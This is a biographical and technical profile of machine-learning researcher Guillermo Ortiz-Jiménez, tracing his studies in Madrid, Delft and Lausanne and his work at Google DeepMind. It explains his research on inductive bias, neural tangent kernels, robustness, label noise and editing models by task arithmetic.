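# Guillermo Ortiz-Jimenez: education, research and work at Google DeepMind

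## Education, positions and collaborators

Guillermo Ortiz-Jiménez (also written Ortiz-Jimenez) is a Spanish researcher in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers learn tasks from examples. He works in London as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He trained as a telecommunications engineer in Madrid, took a master's degree at Delft in the Netherlands, and did his doctorate under Pascal Frossard at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), a Swiss technical university.

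On his home page, Ortiz-Jiménez lists two research interests. The first is responsible AI, which he describes as building tools to make models "more reliable, fair, safe and universally useful". He also describes his job at Google DeepMind as responsible AI. The second is the science of deep learning, especially how changes to an AI system's weights affect its behaviour. His interest in weights dates from his time in Lausanne.

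### Neural networks, weights, training and fine-tuning

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another and has a very large number of adjustable settings. For instance, a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal might take in a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels as 30,000 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel) and return ten scores, one per animal. The numbers pass through a stack of layers. In a simple network, each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed rule to each sum, such as replacing every negative result with zero. Engineers choose the plan of the layers and their connections, called the architecture, beforehand.

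Training sets the weights. They usually begin at random values, so an untrained network's scores are worthless. A training program feeds in examples with known answers, measures how far the outputs fall from those answers with a formula called the loss, and works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the loss smaller. Then it moves each weight a little in the helpful direction:

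new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight)

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each step. If a weight is 0.5, the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The program repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody writes the final weights by hand, and it is hard to tell from them what the network will do with a new photograph. Much of Ortiz-Jiménez's research is about how the weights relate to the behaviour they produce.

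Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task, starting from the weights produced by earlier training. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026), which discusses his 2023 work on the subject, describes a common practice in which researchers train a base network on an initial task, then fine-tune it on several others to obtain a collection of expert models. If the architecture stays the same, the weights of the base and of every expert correspond one to one, so researchers can add and subtract whole sets of weights as lists of numbers.

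### Madrid and Delft

According to his CV, Ortiz-Jiménez studied for a bachelor's degree in telecommunications engineering at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid (UPM) from September 2011 to June 2015 and was the best graduate among about 800 students. The next entry on the CV is Delft, but a short biography at EPFL, written while he was a doctoral student, also lists two early posts. He worked in UPM's Microwaves and Radar Group during 2015 and 2016, and at Philips Healthcare Research in Hamburg in the summer of 2017, halfway through his master's degree. He does not say there what he worked on in either post.

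He studied electrical engineering at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) from September 2016 to August 2018. In 2016 he received a postgraduate fellowship, which he values at about $45,000, from Spain's La Caixa Foundation. Geert Leus and Sundeep Prabhakar Chepuri advised his thesis, *Multidomain Graph Signal Processing*, according to his page at TU Delft's Signal Processing Systems section.

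Most tools for processing signals assume that the measurements sit on a regular grid, like the pixels of an image or the samples of a sound recording. Readings from a road network or a social network instead sit on a graph, a set of points joined by links, with a value at each point. In his thesis, Ortiz-Jiménez developed one mathematical framework for classifying such signals with deep learning and another for sampling them, which means choosing a few points to measure and working out the rest from them. TU Delft's longer profile of him gives the example of a film recommendation service, which could pick which users and which films to ask about and predict everyone's preferences from the answers.

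The thesis earned a 10, the highest possible grade, and the profile quotes his graduation committee calling him "one of the best MSc students I ever met". The profile also calls the work ground-breaking, though a university is bound to be generous about its own prize student. Two peer-reviewed papers on sampling are firmer evidence of the quality of his work. One appeared at a signal-processing conference in 2018 and the other in *IEEE Transactions on Signal Processing* in 2019. He was first author of both, and his co-authors were Mario Coutino, Chepuri and Leus.

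He lists himself as TU Delft's best graduate of 2018, out of about 1,000 students. It is unclear whether the title covers the whole university or only the Faculty of Electrical Engineering, Mathematics and Computer Science, because the university's profile places him in that faculty and mentions no university-wide prize. He also received a National Award for Excellence in Academic Performance from the Spanish government that year.

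### Lausanne, Oxford and Zürich

Ortiz-Jiménez started at EPFL in November 2018 as a doctoral assistant in Signal Processing Laboratory 4 (LTS4), which Frossard heads. His first papers there were fairly close to his work at Delft. He wrote with Clément Vignac and Frossard about the choice of architecture for neural networks that work on graphs, and with Mireille El Gheche and others about optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution of data onto another as efficiently as possible. In 2020 he published two papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, on which features of the data a network uses and which directions it learns easily. From then on his doctoral work was mostly about why deep learning behaves as it does. In the EPFL biography he describes his subject as the "complex interactions between datasets, architectures and optimization".

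He spent January to June 2022 at the University of Oxford, working in Philip Torr's group on robustness, a network's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone disturbs its inputs. The visit was part of the PhD programme of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (TWIML AI's *Tim Rocktäschel*). The programme lets doctoral students work for a time with a second research group while they remain at their home university. ELLIS's *Guillermo Ortiz Jiménez* lists him on the academic track, with EPFL as his university and Oxford as his exchange. His CV lists the programme under 2022, more than three years after he began his doctorate.

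ELLIS wrote at the time that it hoped for a fruitful collaboration with Oxford. The collaboration produced a paper on catastrophic overfitting, which he and seven co-authors, including Torr and Frossard, released in June 2022, the last month of his stay. Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden failure that can occur when engineers use a method that needs little computation to train a network to resist deliberate attacks. A revised version of the paper appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) in 2023.

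From July to October 2022 he was an intern at Google Research in Zürich, where he studied whether privileged information helps a network cope with label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training examples. Privileged information is anything known about an example during training but not when the network is in use, such as who supplied the label. He and his Google colleagues published a paper on the question at the ICML conference in 2023, and three of them, Mark Collier, Rodolphe Jenatton and Efi Kokiopoulou, also co-wrote a follow-up paper with him in 2024.

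Some of Ortiz-Jimenez's awards are for reviewing other researchers' papers. He received best-reviewer awards from two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS in 2021 and ICLR in 2022, and the journal TMLR named him an expert reviewer in 2023.

The records give three different months for the end of his doctorate. His CV lists October 2023 as the end of both the degree and his job as a doctoral assistant, while ELLIS gives 1 May 2023. His home page lists the public thesis defence under December 2023, and EPFL's library record of the thesis, *The inductive bias of deep learning* (2023), gives the exact date as 5 December. The jury consisted of Alexandre Alahi as president, Frossard as thesis director, and Matthieu Wyart, Fanny Yang and Wieland Brendel as examiners. The university's date is the one to use for the defence, since EPFL awarded the degree and the home page gives the same month.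 None of these records gives a reason for the October or May date.

The project's title also changed. ELLIS lists it as a "geometric look" at generalization and robustness. The finished thesis is subtitled *Connecting weights and functions*, and the word "robustness" no longer appears in the title.

His work on task arithmetic, a way of changing a model by adding and subtracting weights, was also presented in a talk at NeurIPS in December 2023. His home page lists the conference as "NeurIPS 2024" in an entry dated December 2023. This looks like a mistake, because the year is 2023 in both his CV and the published paper.

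### Google DeepMind

According to his CV and home page, Ortiz-Jiménez started at Google DeepMind in January 2024, the month after his defence. His research there includes a 2024 paper on the limits of unlearning (removing chosen data or knowledge from a trained model) and work on SynthID-Image, a system that hides an identifying signal in images.

His CV and home page describe the post as ongoing, but neither is dated. His latest dated work is the watermarking paper *SynthID-Image* by Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), submitted on 10 October 2025 with him among its authors. Authorship alone does not show who employed him at the time. The 2026 paper on logit composition only cites his earlier research, so his position in 2026 is unconfirmed.

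### Co-authors

Nearly all his publications are joint work, and his co-authors fall into groups that follow his career moves. The dblp bibliography *Guillermo Ortiz-Jiménez* listed 17 conference and journal papers as of 13 November 2025. The table counts only those papers and excludes preprints, which researchers post online before peer review.

| Co-author | Shared line of work | Papers | Years |
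|---|---|---|---|
| Geert Leus, Sundeep Prabhakar Chepuri | Sampling of signals | 2 | 2018–2019 |
| Pascal Frossard | Almost every subject since Delft | 13 | 2020–2025 |
| Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli | Robustness and inductive bias | 5 | 2020–2022 |
| Apostolos Modas | Robustness and inductive bias | 4 | 2020–2022 |
| Alessandro Favero | Model editing | 2 | 2023–2025 |
| Ke Wang | Model editing, label noise | 3 | 2024–2025 |
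| Sven Gowal | Watermarking | 1 | 2025 |

Inductive bias, in the table, is a learning system's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Ortiz-Jimenez worked on it most closely with Moosavi-Dezfooli and Modas. The three of them and Frossard wrote both of the 2020 NeurIPS papers and a 2021 survey of what attacks on networks can teach about deep learning. In 2022, the four published a method with Rahul Rade for making image classifiers more robust to blur, noise and similar damage. Ortiz-Jimenez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard also wrote a 2021 study of simplified, linear versions of neural networks.

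Ortiz-Jiménez's CV lists Moosavi-Dezfooli as third author of a 2022 conference paper on networks that store images and other signals in their weights. But dblp lists Beril Besbinar as third author of both that paper and its earlier preprint. The table follows dblp, so it counts one paper fewer for Moosavi-Dezfooli than a count based on the CV would.

Favero's collaboration with Ortiz-Jiménez begins with the 2023 paper on task arithmetic, whose only other author is Frossard. On the CV, Ortiz-Jiménez and Favero both have a star beside their names, which usually means equal contribution. Modas has the same star on the two 2020 papers, as do Pau de Jorge on the Oxford paper and Collier on the first Google paper. These stars are the most direct evidence of how the work was shared, and they suggest that a co-author often did half of the research that appears to be Ortiz-Jiménez's own.

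Ortiz-Jiménez kept working with Frossard after moving to London. Three papers from 2024 and 2025 have Ke Wang as first author and Frossard as last, with Ortiz-Jiménez in between. Two of them continue the work on combining and editing models, one with Favero as a co-author, and the third is the follow-up on label noise.

Ortiz-Jiménez and Gowal have written two papers together. One is a peer-reviewed paper from 2025 on how hard it is to build a watermark (a hidden signal that marks where content came from) that anyone can detect and nobody can easily remove. The other is SynthID-Image, which dblp lists only as a preprint. It has 26 authors, with Gowal first and Ortiz-Jiménez fifth. Two of the others, Ilia Shumailov and Jamie Hayes, had already written the unlearning paper with Ortiz-Jiménez in 2024.

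In machine learning, the first author has usually done the most work on a paper, and the last is often the supervisor. Ortiz-Jiménez is first author of ten of the 17 papers, all from 2023 or earlier. He is a middle author on every paper released since he joined Google DeepMind. This is common for someone who has finished a doctorate and joined a large team, but it makes his contribution to the recent work much harder to identify than his contribution to the doctoral papers.

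## Doctoral experiments on what neural networks learn easily

In his thesis, *The inductive bias of deep learning*, Ortiz-Jiménez studied why neural networks tend to learn some solutions rather than others. He asked how a network's weights relate to the function it computes, and why that relation makes some functions easier to learn than others.

The question matters in practice because engineers found most successful architectures by trial and error. They keep designs that score well on standard tests, even if they don't know which solutions those designs favour. Without that knowledge, it is hard to predict what new kinds of data a design will fail on. The thesis starts with one of the simplest classification tasks, separating two classes with a flat boundary, then moves to linear approximations of networks, networks that store images, and the editing of trained models.

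### Neural anisotropy directions

Take the task of sorting grey images of 32 by 32 pixels into two classes. Each image is a list of 1,024 numbers, or a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern of light and dark that one can add to an image or subtract from it. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, built data sets in which a single pattern v decides the class:

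x = εyv + w

Here x is the image, y is its label (+1 or −1, with equal chance), ε is the strength of the pattern, and w is random noise in every direction except v. Because there is no noise along v, the amount of v in an image determines its label, and a flat boundary perpendicular to v separates the classes perfectly.

For v, the researchers used wave patterns ranging from broad bands to fine stripes. For each pattern, they generated 10,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with ε set to 1 and the noise in every other direction three times as strong. They then trained a network from scratch for 20 passes through the data and measured its accuracy on the test images. Only the direction changed between runs, so any consistent difference in accuracy must come from the direction.

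They compared logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the pixels, with four convolutional networks (LeNet, VGG-11, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121), which scan an image with small filters. Logistic regression classified the test images perfectly in every direction. The convolutional networks did well in some directions and badly in others, though all except LeNet reached nearly 100% on the training images by fitting the noise. The researchers plotted the accuracies as maps and drew their conclusions from the differences between directions, because they had not tuned the networks for the best scores.

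Much of the effect came from pooling, a step that shrinks the image inside the network, for example by averaging neighbouring values. Shrinking can make fine patterns look like coarse ones, so noise at one frequency mixes with the signal at another. When the researchers removed the pooling layers, accuracy evened out across the wave patterns. This is also evidence against the explanation that the networks were too big for the task, because removing pooling raised test accuracy even though it gave the network more capacity to memorize.

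Wave patterns were a convenient choice, but nothing guarantees that they match the directions that matter most to a given network. Random patterns are no better: the networks scored about the same on nearly all of them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore defined the neural anisotropy directions (NADs) of an architecture as a list of directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how readily the network separates data along them. They estimated the list without any training:

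1. Draw random weights for the architecture, as if training were about to begin.
2. Take one input and measure how the output changes as each pixel goes up and down. The result is a gradient, a list of 1,024 sensitivities.
3. Repeat with many fresh draws of the weights.
4. Apply principal component analysis to the gradients. This finds the direction in which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on.

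The researchers reasoned that if few random networks respond to a pattern, training can reach few solutions that use it. For logistic regression, the mathematically derived variation is equal in all directions, which is consistent with its perfect scores. The researchers got meaningful results only when they changed the pixels by a very large amount, and they left a full explanation of this for later work.

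When they repeated the experiment with the NADs in place of the wave patterns, accuracy fell steadily from the start of the list to the end. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which performed best of these networks on ordinary photographs, had the strongest bias. "Hard to learn" here means that the network needs more examples. With enough examples, ResNet-18 classified the images perfectly wherever v was in the list.

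Two further tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In one, the researchers added to every training photograph a faint mark that gave away its class. When the mark lay along an early NAD, ResNet-18 learned the mark and did badly on unmarked photographs, but when it lay along a late one, the network learned almost as if the mark were absent. In the other, they moved whatever the photographs contained along the first NAD to the last, along the second to the second-last, and so on. The photographs lost no information and the networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly, but test accuracy dropped significantly. These architectures seem to work on photographs partly because their early NADs coincide with the patterns that distinguish the classes.

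### What altered data can establish

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how far an input must be moved in a given direction before it crosses a network's decision boundary and the network's answer changes. On artificial data, the median distance was 2.50 along the one direction that carried the label and 12.36 at right angles to it, so the boundary was much closer in the informative direction. When they swapped the coarse and fine patterns in handwritten digits and in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained new networks on the altered images, the directions with short and long distances largely swapped too.

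The swap matters because nobody knows beforehand which features of real photographs a network relies on. Researchers cannot tell from observing a trained network whether its boundary comes from the data, the architecture or the training method. If they change only the data and the boundary changes too, the data is at least part of the cause. Nearly all the doctoral experiments use this design.

An experiment like this can show that a mechanism exists, and a single counterexample can refute a general belief, such as that a bigger network can learn anything a simpler one can. It gives much less information about how often the mechanism matters in a large model that people use. The NAD experiments used small images, correct labels and networks trained from random weights. Language models have a different architecture, the transformer, and learn from enormous mixed collections of text. Ortiz-Jiménez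 and colleagues named transformers as a natural next step for their method but did not test any. Applying the findings to a language model would require repeating the intervention on it.

### The linear approximation and the neural tangent kernel

A network's output depends on its weights in a complicated way, but a short enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, compared networks with the straight-line version:

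f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)ᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

In this formula, θ is the list of current weights, θ₀ is the list of starting weights, and ∇f(x; θ₀) is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is how fast the output for input x changes as that weight leaves its starting value. Multiplying each weight's movement by its slope and adding the products gives the predicted change in the output. For example, if a toy network has one weight and computes θ²x, the slope at a starting weight of 1 is 2x. The prediction is close when the weight moves to 1.1, where the true output is 1.21x and the predicted output is 1.2x, but it is much less accurate when the weight moves to 2, where the true output is 4x and the predicted output is 3x.

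The neural tangent kernel (NTK) compares the slopes for two inputs:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ∇f(x′; θ₀)

When the kernel value for x and x′ is large, the same weight changes move both outputs, so a training step on x also shifts the output for x′. In the toy network the kernel is 4xx′. For certain infinitely wide networks, the approximation is exact and the kernel stays constant during training, so mathematicians can prove how well such networks will do on new data. Real networks have a finite width, and by 2021 some researchers doubted that the NTK could help explain them.

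To find out, the researchers needed a series of tasks of known difficulty, so they used the eigenfunctions of a kernel, which are basic patterns ordered from the easiest for the linear model to the hardest. They replaced the real class of each CIFAR-10 photograph with a label of +1 or −1, given by the sign of one eigenfunction. Then they trained three networks (a plain one with two hidden layers, LeNet and ResNet-18) and the linear version of each.

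Accuracy fell along the series for both the networks and their linear versions, and on the harder tasks the networks took more steps and their weights moved further. The linear versions were considerably more accurate than the networks, whereas earlier studies had found networks ahead on standard image tasks. On a second series, built from NADs that the researchers had derived from the NTK, the order of difficulty was again the same for both, but the networks were more accurate. The NTK could therefore be used to rank these tasks by difficulty, but not to predict a network's accuracy or even whether the network would outperform its linear version.

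Both series came from the networks' own linear approximations, so the ranking result is weaker evidence that the NTK can rank everyday tasks, such as telling dog breeds apart or reading road signs.

The scores differ because a real network's slopes change as it trains, which changes its kernel. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and measured how much of the labelling lay along the kernel's 50 leading patterns.

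| Network | Before training | After training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 26.0% | 63.6% | 67.6% |
| LeNet | 25.8% | 83.0% | 75.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 22.7% | 96.7% | 81.4% |

During training, the kernel becomes more aligned with the training labels, which helps explain why networks fit their training data much faster than linear models do. This alignment can also hurt generalization. On one of the harder eigenfunction tasks, a linear model using the trained ResNet-18's kernel fitted the training data faster than one using the initial kernel but scored much lower on new images.

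The approximation works best when training ends close to the starting weights, and Ortiz-Jiménez returned to it in his work on editing models. He also applied it to implicit neural representations, networks that store a signal such as an image by learning to return its value at any coordinates. In *A Structured Dictionary Perspective on Implicit Neural Representations*, Yüce, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2021) showed that most of these networks can build a signal only from waves whose frequencies are sums and differences of whole-number multiples of the input frequencies. With a badly chosen input frequency, one network reproduced a picture as several overlapping copies. Halving the frequency removed the copies but left the picture blurred.

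### Corrupted images, attacks and wrong labels

The remaining studies deal with networks that learn from imperfect data or have to cope with it. In *PRIME* (2021), Modas, Rade and colleagues tried to make image classifiers resist common corruptions such as blur, noise, snow and compression damage. A classifier trained only on clean photographs does badly on such images, and a training set cannot include every kind of damage. Earlier methods combined many tricks, which made it hard to tell which ones helped.

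PRIME uses three basic transformations, which apply a random filter to the image, smoothly shift its points, and remap its colours. For each, the researchers fixed a range of strengths and a degree of smoothness, then used the most random distribution within those limits to avoid favouring any particular kind of damage. During training, the program makes several copies of each photograph, applies a random chain of transformations to each copy, and blends the copies with the original in random proportions.

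The test images had 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy in per cent. AugMix is an earlier method that also blends altered copies. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Data set | Clean, standard training | Clean, PRIME | Corrupted, standard training | Corrupted, AugMix | Corrupted, PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 74.0 | 88.6 | 89.8 |
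| CIFAR-100 | 76.7 | 78.4 | 51.9 | 64.9 | 68.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | 88.0 | 85.9 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 71.6 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 77.0 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 55.0 |

On ImageNet-100, training with PRIME took 1.27 times as long as standard training, compared with 1.20 times for AugMix. Combining PRIME with DeepAugment, a heavier method that distorts images with other neural networks, raised accuracy on corrupted ImageNet to 59.9%. The gain sometimes comes with lower accuracy on clean images, as the ImageNet-100 row shows. Modas and colleagues found that strengthening the transformations increased robustness but reduced clean accuracy up to a point, beyond which both declined slightly.

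When the researchers tested each transformation separately, colour changes alone raised accuracy on noisy ImageNet-100 images from 27.3% to 67.4%, although they never added noise in training. Blending seems to be the reason, since mixtures of recoloured copies look grainy. Some of PRIME's training images therefore resemble the test corruptions, and its advantage might shrink on very different kinds of damage. However, the researchers also report gains on other robustness tests.

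These 2021 scores compare PRIME with the methods of that time on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which are modest convolutional networks. Modas and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers had already found transformers trained on very large image collections to be more robust than standard convolutional networks. The scores are good evidence that a few simple transformations could match or beat more elaborate ones, but they don't show how well today's best image models handle corrupted images.

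Catastrophic overfitting is a collapse in a network's accuracy under attack that can occur during training on attacked images when each attack is computed in a single step. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) induced this failure in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* by adding a faint pattern for each class to CIFAR-10 photographs. A pattern about as strong as the attack reduced accuracy under attack to zero, even at attack sizes that caused no such failure with the original photographs. Much weaker or much stronger patterns did not have this effect. The researchers concluded that the failure is a shortcut in which the network ends up classifying by the easy pattern and loses the more complex features that would have made it robust.

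Work on privileged information shows that shortcuts can also help. In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023), Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues used other neural networks to relabel ImageNet, leaving only 16.2% of the training labels correct. Ordinary training then reached 47.7% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. The best method using privileged information, in this case facts about the labelling networks such as their confidence and accuracy, reached 55.6%. When the researchers supplied the training label itself as the privileged information, the same method's accuracy fell to 0.8%, because the network could copy the label instead of learning from the image. Privileged information helped most when it made wrong labels easy to tell from correct ones and let the network memorize the wrong ones without harming what it learned from the images. The follow-up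 method, *Pi-DUAL* (2023), uses privileged information to distinguish correct labels from wrong ones.

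## Editing models by adding and subtracting weights

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced task arithmetic, a method of editing models by adding and subtracting weights, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2023. Later that year, Ortiz-Jiménez, Favero and Frossard published an explanation of why the method works and a way to improve it. Ortiz-Jiménez and Favero were equal first authors.

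### Task vectors

Fine-tuning a model on one task moves its weights, and the task vector records how far each weight moved:

τ = θ* − θ₀

Here θ₀ is the list of starting weights and θ* is the list after fine-tuning. Suppose a model has only two weights, which start at (2.0, 1.0). Fine-tuning on task A moves them to (2.5, 1.0), so A's task vector is (0.5, 0). Fine-tuning the original model on task B instead moves them to (2.0, 0.4), so B's task vector is (0, −0.6). Adding both vectors to the starting weights gives (2.5, 0.4), a model that should be good at both tasks. Subtracting A's vector from the starting weights gives (1.5, 1.0), a model that should be bad at A but about the same as before on other tasks. Researchers first multiply the vectors by a scaling factor α, which they choose by testing several values on examples held out from training. With α = 0.5, adding both vectors would give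 (2.25, 0.7).

When Ilharco and colleagues added the vectors for two image tasks, the resulting model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialist models. They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of outputs that a classifier rated as toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the change matters.

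It is not obvious why adding and subtracting weights should work, because tasks can interfere with each other even when they change different weights, as they do in the two-weight example. Suppose the model in that example multiplies its input x by both weights. After fine-tuning on A, the output is 2.5 × 1.0 × x, or 2.5x. Adding B's vector as well changes the output to 2.5 × 0.4 × x, or 1.0x, and the model may now get task A wrong.

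### Testing the linear explanation

Mitchell Wortsman and others had suggested that task arithmetic worked because the linear approximation from Ortiz-Jiménez's earlier work held during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning often moves the weights only slightly. If they stay close enough to their starting values for the approximation to hold, adding weight changes together also adds together the output changes they produce.

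Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard tested this explanation on CLIP in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), an oral paper at NeurIPS. CLIP learns from images paired with captions and can classify a photograph by comparing it with written class names. If the explanation were right, the linear approximation of CLIP should perform about as well as CLIP itself when given the same fine-tuned weights. The approximation did much worse on single tasks at all three model sizes tested.

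That result left open the possibility that only the linear part matters when vectors are added. To test this, the researchers added the vectors for eight tasks in both the ordinary model and its linear approximation. In the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, average accuracy was 71.4% in the ordinary model and 57.1% in the approximation, so task arithmetic in ordinary models must depend on more than their linear part.

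Although the approximation was less accurate on the individual tasks, it was better at keeping them separate. After addition, it kept 81.9% of its single-task accuracy, compared with 76.5% for the ordinary model. After subtraction, its accuracy on the unwanted task was 14.8%, compared with 24.0% for the ordinary model.

### Weight disentanglement

The researchers called this separation weight disentanglement. A model has it if each task vector changes the output only for inputs that belong to its own task:

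f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀ + α_tτ_t) if x belongs to task t

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to none of the tasks

Suppose an engineer adds one vector for traffic signs and another for satellite images. The model's output for a traffic sign should be the same as if the engineer had added only the first vector, and its output for a photograph of a cat should not change. A linear model does not automatically meet this condition, because adding the satellite vector can still change its output for traffic signs.

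The researchers defined a disentanglement error to measure how much two task vectors interfere with each other. They take test images from the first task and measure how often the model with both vectors predicts a different class from the model with only the first vector. They do the same for the second task, using the second vector, and add the two rates. An error of zero means that neither vector changes the predictions on the other's task. The measure doesn't use the correct answers, so a model can have zero error and still misclassify most images.

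In CLIP, the error was small near the starting weights and grew when the scaling factors rose above 1. This helps explain why the best factor is usually below 1. The linear approximations had low error over a much wider range.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues correctly describe weight disentanglement as the only necessary condition for task arithmetic, but the condition is mathematically equivalent to their definition of successful task arithmetic, so it explains less than it seems to. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026), Liu, Yin and colleagues object that the condition describes the desired outcome but not its cause.

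The 2023 paper does contain two clues about the cause of disentanglement. The first is that it comes from the initial, general training. When the researchers fine-tuned copies of ViT-B/32 from random weights, the copies averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but adding their vectors produced a model with 5.5% accuracy, about the same as the 5.3% it had before any training. The second clue comes from the eigenfunctions, or basic patterns, of CLIP's neural tangent kernel. The patterns that the model used for a set of satellite images were much stronger on those images than on photographs of cars. The researchers proved that a linear model can do task arithmetic perfectly if each task uses only patterns that are zero outside its own inputs.

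In *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2024), Frossard and two EPFL colleagues, Hazimeh and Favero, looked for weight disentanglement in image models trained without captions and found it in every model they tested. They thank Ortiz-Jiménez for his guidance. They also found that leaving the main network unchanged and training only a small final layer for each task, which takes less computation, usually came within two or three percentage points of task addition's accuracy. For one model, DINO, adding task vectors brought no gain.

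### Fine-tuning the linear version

The linear approximation kept tasks apart but did poorly on each of them, so the researchers fine-tuned the approximation itself. Training could then find the weights that suited the approximation best, which closed most of the gap in single-task accuracy.

They used the eight image tasks from Ilharco's work, which include recognizing car models, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite scenes. For addition, they added all eight vectors and measured average accuracy across the tasks. For subtraction, they removed one task at a time and used ImageNet as a control. They chose the scaling factor that most reduced accuracy on the unwanted task while keeping at least 95% of the model's original ImageNet accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

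| Model | Fine-tuning | After addition | Unwanted task after subtraction | ImageNet after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Ordinary | 71.4 | 24.0 | 60.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | Linear | 76.5 | 10.9 | 60.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | Ordinary | 75.5 | 19.2 | 64.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | Linear | 81.3 | 11.3 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | Ordinary | 85.1 | 18.0 | 72.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | Linear | 88.5 | 7.9 | 72.5 |

Linear fine-tuning gave better results in both operations for every model. Its advantage in addition was smallest for ViT-L/14, the largest of the three, and the researchers suggest that larger models already behave more linearly during fine-tuning. Favero's 2025 doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, also includes the result.

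Linear fine-tuning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on an image model trained on ImageNet labels instead of captions, reaching 41.8% after addition compared with 54.9%. The tasks interfered with each other less, but not enough to make up for the linear model's weaker performance on each one.

The definition of disentanglement also assumes that different tasks have different inputs. It covers recognising traffic signs and classifying satellite images, but not two tasks that use the same photographs, such as naming a car's model and naming its colour. Many of the changes people want to make to a language model involve tasks that share inputs, because the same prompt can require several abilities at once.

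A linearized model also usually takes two to three times as long to run as an ordinary one, because the computer must calculate a derivative alongside every step. Training it takes roughly twice the computation and memory.

The researchers measured forgetting only by accuracy. A score of 10.9% is fairly close to the 5.3% of an untrained network, but the weights may still contain the knowledge. Anyone who has the task vector can undo the subtraction by adding it back. This is a serious limitation of using unlearning to control what a model can produce, a problem that Ortiz-Jiménez took up at Google DeepMind.

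### Finding and protecting what a model has learned

Ortiz-Jiménez's next paper on the subject, *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2024), examined why accuracy falls when engineers add many task vectors together. It showed that a model can score badly on a task while its weights still hold the information it needs to do well. According to a note in the paper, Ortiz-Jiménez did the work while at EPFL.

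One possible reason was that tasks overwrite each other's changes. To test this, the researchers randomly split the weights into eight equal parts and let each task change only its own part, which made overwriting impossible. Accuracy still fell from 89.8% for the separate models to 68.8% for the combined one. With ordinary fine-tuning, it fell by almost the same amount, from 92.8% to 71.5%. As in the two-weight example, changes to different weights can still interfere with each other in the output.

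The researchers then looked for each task's information in the sum of ordinary task vectors. Their method, TALL-masks, keeps or discards the combined change to each weight according to a simple rule:

keep the change if |τ_t| ≥ λ × |τ_sum − τ_t|

Here τ_t is the change that task t made to the weight, τ_sum is the combined change from all tasks, and λ sets how strict the rule is. With λ = 1 and a combined change of 0.6, the method keeps the change if task t contributed 0.5 and the other tasks contributed 0.1. If task t contributed only 0.1, the method discards the change and the weight returns to its starting value.

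With the right mask, the combined model recovered more than 99% of the accuracy of each separate model. The masks take up little space, so an engineer can store the starting model, one combined vector and a mask per task instead of a full model per task. For 20 image models, this reduced storage from 57 to 8.2 gigabytes and kept 99.7% of the performance. The engineer has to know which task an input belongs to to choose its mask.

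A second method in the paper, Consensus Merging, doesn't require that choice. It permanently discards changes that matter to only one task or to none. On 20 image tasks, it raised average accuracy by 4.9 percentage points over plain task arithmetic.

The recovery experiment shows that low accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model has lost information. The experiment used addition, so it does not show that subtraction also leaves knowledge in the model.

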